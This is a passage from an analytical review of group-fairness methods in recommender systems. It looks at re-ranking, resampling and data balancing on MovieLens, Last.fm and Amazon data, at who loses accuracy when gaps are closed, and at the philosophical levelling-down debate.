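The small group bears most of the loss because its average is easier to move. Changing one user's list quality by $\delta$ moves the average of a group of $n$ users by $\delta/n$. With 85 active customers and 915 others, worsening one active customer's list narrows the gap almost 11 times as much as improving another customer's list by the same amount. The program selects the swaps that close the gap with the least loss, so it mostly lowers the active group's list quality. The same would happen wherever the better-served group is the smaller one.

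### Which purchases the program knows about

To calculate F1, the program needs relevance judgments for the candidates. Li and colleagues do not say where these come from, and their published code originally covered only the re-ranking step. *Experiments on Generalizability of User-Oriented Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Rahmani, Naghiaei and colleagues, 2022) lists the method among those that assume access to relevance judgments.

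The published results suggest that the program used the held-out test purchases. Li and colleagues report 36 F1 gaps after re-ranking, all measured on the test data. Every gap lies within 0.02 of a multiple of 0.1, and 23 are exact multiples, such as 1.00, 2.00 and 5.00. About four would be expected by chance, and four of the 36 NDCG gaps, which the program did not limit, are exact multiples. Most likely, Li and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to round numbers and the program met those limits on the test purchases. If it had used other purchases, such as those set aside for validation, the gaps in the test data would have scattered around the limits.

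If this is right, the gains would not carry over to a real shop. A program with access to the test purchases can improve an inactive customer's list by adding a product the customer is about to buy. The rise in overall NDCG from 38.9% to 40.1% would then not be evidence that closing a gap can also make recommendations more accurate.

A re-ranking program that doesn't know which items are relevant has to estimate their relevance. If its estimate rises with the recommender's score, as any estimate based only on that score should, each user's original list already contains the items with the highest estimates. No swap can then raise a list's estimated relevance, so the program can meet the limit on the gap between groups only by making the better-served group's lists worse. Re-ranking can help the worse-served group only if it uses information that the original scores left out.

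### The replication

Rahmani and colleagues rebuilt the method and tested it with six recommenders on eight datasets covering films, music, books, places, consumer reviews and Amazon products. They estimated relevance from the training data. They separated out either the most active 5% of users or the 20% with the most popular items in their histories, and compared that group with everyone else.

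Over the 96 tests, the gap shrank by 42% on average and NDCG rose by 4.4%. The gap shrank least on Amazon product data, the only kind in the original study, and more on datasets with long user histories.

Overall accuracy did not improve in every case. On Last.fm, two of the six recommenders were already more accurate for the less active users, and re-ranking left their lists unchanged. Grouping users by popular items revealed a gap in all six, but narrowing it lowered overall NDCG in five. For one of these five, a neural network called VAECF, NDCG fell from 0.081 to 0.054 for the advantaged fifth of users and rose from 0.050 to 0.053 for the others, which lowered the overall average from 0.056 to 0.054. A group of 20% counts four times as much in the average as a group of 5%, so its losses are harder to offset.

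The source of the other users' gains is also unclear. On Epinions, a consumer review site, NeuMF's NDCG for less active users rose from 0.043 to 0.049. An estimate that followed the recommender's scores could have produced this rise only by accident. Rahmani and colleagues say they based their estimate on the training data and the model's predictions, but they do not explain what it adds to the scores. Their replication therefore confirms that re-ranking narrows the measured gap, but it does not show whether an operator could expect the same benefit for less active users.

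### Equal accuracy and independence in one test

Boratto, Fenu and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer Fairness in Recommender Systems*, compared methods that had previously been tested separately. They collected 15 published methods, managed to run eight, and tested those on 6,040 MovieLens users and 268 Last.fm listeners, grouped by gender and by age.

They measured the accuracy gap and also how far the predicted scores depended on the user's group. For the second they used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic (KS),

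$$\text{KS} = \max_s \big| F_0(s) - F_1(s) \big|$$

where $F_g(s)$ is the share of predicted scores in group $g$ that are no higher than $s$. KS is 0 if both groups' scores have the same distribution and 1 if the distributions do not overlap at all.

The table shows results for men and women on MovieLens. Resampling trains the recommender on a random subset of the ratings in which men and women are equally represented. The balanced-neighbours method bases each user's recommendations on equal numbers of men and women. Fair co-clustering sorts users and films into clusters that are meant to reflect taste but not gender.

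| Method and recommender | NDCG | Accuracy gap | KS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling, UserKNN | 0.137 → 0.131 | 0.031 → 0.024 | 0.074 → 0.052 |
| Resampling, ItemKNN | 0.140 → 0.134 | 0.038 → 0.030 | 0.030 → 0.031 |
| Re-ranking, BiasedMF | 0.112 → 0.112 | 0.016 → 0.013 | 0.033 → 0.006 |
| Balanced neighbours, SLIM-U | 0.084 → 0.084 | 0.022 → 0.028 | 0.032 → 0.115 |
| Fair co-clustering, LBM | 0.044 → 0.021 | 0.006 → 0.004 | 0.013 → 0.025 |

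Few methods reduced either measure by much, and they rarely reduced both. Re-ranking seems to be an exception, but its KS was 0.006 with all four recommenders it was applied to. Such different models are unlikely to produce the same KS, so the figure may reflect the format of the re-ranked output.

The method of Kamishima and colleagues, which makes predicted ratings independent of gender, shows how the two aims can conflict. On MovieLens, the version based on the Bhattacharyya distance reduced KS from 0.056 to 0.032, but women's prediction error then exceeded men's by 0.046 stars, up from 0.029.

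One likely reason is that women are the smaller group. In the earlier example, where 30% of users were women, equalising the average predictions with the least loss of accuracy meant adding 0.14 stars for every woman and subtracting 0.06 for every man. If the predictions were right on average, this raises the mean squared error by 0.0196 for women and only 0.0036 for men. This explanation also fits the MovieLens results for age, where the smaller group, older users, had the lower error and lost part of its lead. It does not fit Last.fm, where the smaller groups' lead grew, although 268 listeners are too few to support a firm conclusion.

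Recommending the most popular films to everyone left a large accuracy gap on MovieLens, as in the tests by Malitesta and colleagues. This method's KS was only 0.007, but its NDCG gap of 0.035 was larger than that of every other untreated recommender except ItemKNN.

### Who lost accuracy

Boratto and colleagues report overall accuracy and the gap, and each group's accuracy follows from these. If a share $p$ of users are women and the gap $D$ is men's NDCG minus women's,

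$$M_{\text{women}} = M - (1-p)\,D \qquad M_{\text{men}} = M + p\,D$$

On MovieLens, 28.3% of users are women. The last row of the table uses results from *Consumer Fairness Benchmark in Recommendation*, a 2023 follow-up by the same team, Boratto, Fenu and colleagues.

| Method and recommender | Women's NDCG | Men's NDCG |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling, UserKNN | 0.115 → 0.114 | 0.146 → 0.138 |
| Resampling, ItemKNN | 0.113 → 0.112 | 0.151 → 0.142 |
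| Resampling, most popular films | 0.085 → 0.082 | 0.120 → 0.112 |
| Re-ranking, BiasedMF (2022 test) | 0.101 → 0.103 | 0.117 → 0.116 |
| Re-ranking, BiasedMF (follow-up) | 0.100 → 0.050 | 0.117 → 0.051 |

Changes of 0.001 or 0.002 may be due to rounding. Resampling narrowed the gap by making recommendations less accurate for men, without improving them for women. This is not surprising, because resampling removes ratings by men and adds none by women.

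In the follow-up, re-ranking nearly closed the gap by halving accuracy for both groups. The 2022 test showed no such loss, and the team does not explain the difference. A stricter limit on the gap may have caused the loss.

The follow-up assessed methods on eight properties. Four concern practical use: whether a method can run on many recommenders, be reproduced by others, handle large datasets, and still work on recommenders it was not designed for. The other four concern results: whether it avoids reversing the gap, works for any dataset and grouping, copes with unbalanced data, and preserves accuracy. Re-ranking and resampling were better than average on the most properties, but neither worked reliably on recommenders they were not designed for. Re-ranking was also the only method to reduce the gap consistently across datasets and groupings, but this consistency means little without checking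 how much accuracy each group lost.

### Balancing the training data

Operators can also balance data by repeating women's histories more often instead of discarding men's. Goksu and colleagues did this when training a language model on MovieLens. They kept the number of training examples at 99,900 and drew half from each gender, so each woman supplied 36 examples on average and each man 14. They then checked whether one held-out film per user appeared among ten recommendations.

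| Training data | Users whose film appeared | Gap, men and women | Gap, under 35 and older |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.47% | 0.45 points | 0.69 points |
| Balanced by gender | 11.32% | 1.21 points | not reported |
| Balanced by age | 12.39% | not reported | 0.38 points |
| With added facts about films | 12.24% | 0.10 points | 0.32 points |

Balancing by gender was meant to close the gender gap but widened it. However, the gap has a standard error of about one point, because the test included only 1,375 women with one film each. Goksu and colleagues also trained each version only once. For both reasons, neither the wider gender gap nor the narrower gaps in the other rows are reliable.

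The published gaps don't show which gender was ahead, but women's hit rate could have risen by at most 0.05 points, while men's fell by at least 0.7 points. Duplicating women's histories added no new information about what women like, and it reduced the share of examples from men, some of whose tastes women share.

### The levelling-down objection

In his lecture *Equality or Priority?*, the philosopher Derek Parfit objected to the view that inequality is bad in itself. On that view, if some people are blind, blinding everyone else would be better in one respect, although nobody would gain. Parfit suggested that people who reject this conclusion may instead think that benefits matter more the worse off a person is, whether or not anyone else is better off.

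Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell applied the levelling-down objection to machine learning in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023). They argue that methods which enforce equal performance often harm the better-off groups, or every group, and that researchers usually adopt this strict form of equality by default. In medicine, levelling down could mean missing cancers that the original system would have found. They recommend "levelling up" instead, by requiring a minimum standard of performance for each group.

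The egalitarian philosopher Larry Temkin replies that levelling down is better in one respect but not overall, because equality is only one value among several. He also questions the assumption behind the levelling-down objection, that nothing can be better in any respect unless it is better for someone. For example, many people think it would be bad if the wicked lived better than the good, even if changing this benefited nobody. An egalitarian can therefore call the accuracy gap on MovieLens unfair and still refuse to close it by resampling.

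Another reply is that making recommendations worse for the better-served group can help other groups in ways that NDCG does not measure. Job seekers compete, so if a platform finds the best vacancies for men sooner than for women, women's chances fall. Slowing the service for men to match would then help women. This argument is weak for films, because women gain nothing when men's recommendations get worse.

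A practical argument for a strict rule is that a company required to close the gap has a reason to improve its service for women, because it would lose money by serving men badly. But this works only if the company can make that improvement at a reasonable cost. Otherwise the cheapest way to comply is to make men's recommendations less accurate.

A loss to the better-served group is levelling down only if nobody gains from it. If the figures for grocery shoppers could be taken at face value, most customers would have gained 3 points each, while a few would have lost 18 each. Parfit's objection does not apply to such a transfer, and maximin would favour it. The question is then whether the many smaller gains outweigh the few larger losses. Resampling on MovieLens, by contrast, made recommendations worse for men without improving them for women.

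### Adding a minimum quality level

One remedy is to limit the gap and also require a minimum accuracy $t$ for every group:

$$\max\ M \quad \text{subject to} \quad |M_1 - M_0| \le \varepsilon, \quad M_0 \ge t, \quad M_1 \ge t$$

A minimum NDCG of 0.11 on MovieLens would have ruled out the re-ranked lists in the follow-up, which scored about 0.05 for both groups. But it would have allowed resampling with UserKNN, which left women at 0.114 and lowered men to 0.138. A single minimum prevents very low accuracy but still lets the operator reduce accuracy for the better-served group to that minimum.

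Under a stricter rule, no group's accuracy may fall below its level before the change. None of the five changes in the table would clearly pass. If no re-ranking of the existing scores can close the gap without breaking this rule, the operator needs better data or a better model to close it.

Taturyan and colleagues set a target for accuracy as well as a limit on the gap. They argue that maximising average accuracy rules out equally poor rankings when parity applies only overall, but not when it applies within each category of jobs. A system could then give both men and women poor managerial offers and keep the average up with good administrative ones, so they set a separate target for each category. However, their formula measures the squared distance from the target, which penalises accuracy above the target as much as accuracy below it. An operator who sets the target too low could therefore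 end up with worse recommendations than necessary. Setting a minimum instead of a target would avoid this.

Maximising the average does not protect every group either. *User Fairness, Item Fairness, and Diversity for Rankings in Two-Sided Markets* (2020) proves that it can leave a group of users with no useful results, even when another ranking would give every group some. The operator could guarantee each individual a minimum instead of each group, but Seputis and colleagues note that maximising the lowest individual value takes a lot of computation.

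### Adding information instead of moving accuracy

Re-ranking and resampling use only data that the operator already has. Methods that give the recommender new information, or make better use of the data, can in principle help one group without harming another. Researchers have tested far fewer changes to the data than changes to training. Vassøy and Langseth count 27 uses of MovieLens in work on fairness between groups such as men and women. The researchers changed how the model learns in 22 of these, its output in three, and the data beforehand in only two.

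One method that Boratto and colleagues tested adds invented users to the training data, with ratings chosen to make errors more equal across groups. With a matrix factorisation model on Last.fm, it reduced the overall error from 1.490 to 1.189 and the gender gap from 0.145 to 0.029. Men and women both got more accurate predictions.

But the original model was unusually bad, with a higher error than the 1.239 obtained by predicting from average ratings alone. Another version of the same type of model, with no fairness method, had an error of 1.145 and a gap of 0.016, so fitting the model properly would have helped both groups more than the invented users did. On MovieLens, where the original model was sound, the invented users left the gender gap at 0.034. Removing gender from embeddings by adversarial training produced a similarly large improvement on Last.fm, but that model had also started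 out worse than predicting from average ratings.

*Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter*, by Goksu and colleagues, reports a small test of adding real information, in which the language model received 7,683 questions and answers about films' genres and plots. Overall accuracy fell by 0.23 points, compared with 1.15 points for gender balancing. Both gaps narrowed, but the changes could be due to chance.

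Ekstrand and Pera want the remedy to fit the cause, and they add that regular checks of each group's accuracy would show whether a later update undoes an improvement. When one system cannot suit everyone, a company can build another for the people it serves badly, as Spotify did with an app for children. *Intra- and Inter-Group Optimal Transport for User-Oriented Fairness in Recommender Systems* traces the gap between active and inactive users to the training process, which would also explain why changing only the finished recommendation lists achieves so little.

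These remedies cost the company money but do not reduce accuracy for other users, and they do not always narrow the gap. Suppose better descriptions of films raise NDCG from 0.115 to 0.125 for women and from 0.146 to 0.160 for men. The gap grows from 0.031 to 0.035, which is worse under a strict test of equal accuracy, even though women get better recommendations. Resampling passes the same test without improving recommendations for women.

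The most direct remedy for women's less accurate recommendations on MovieLens would be to collect more ratings from women. These experiments instead discarded men's ratings, duplicated women's, or added synthetic users, so they cannot show how much of the gap new data would close.
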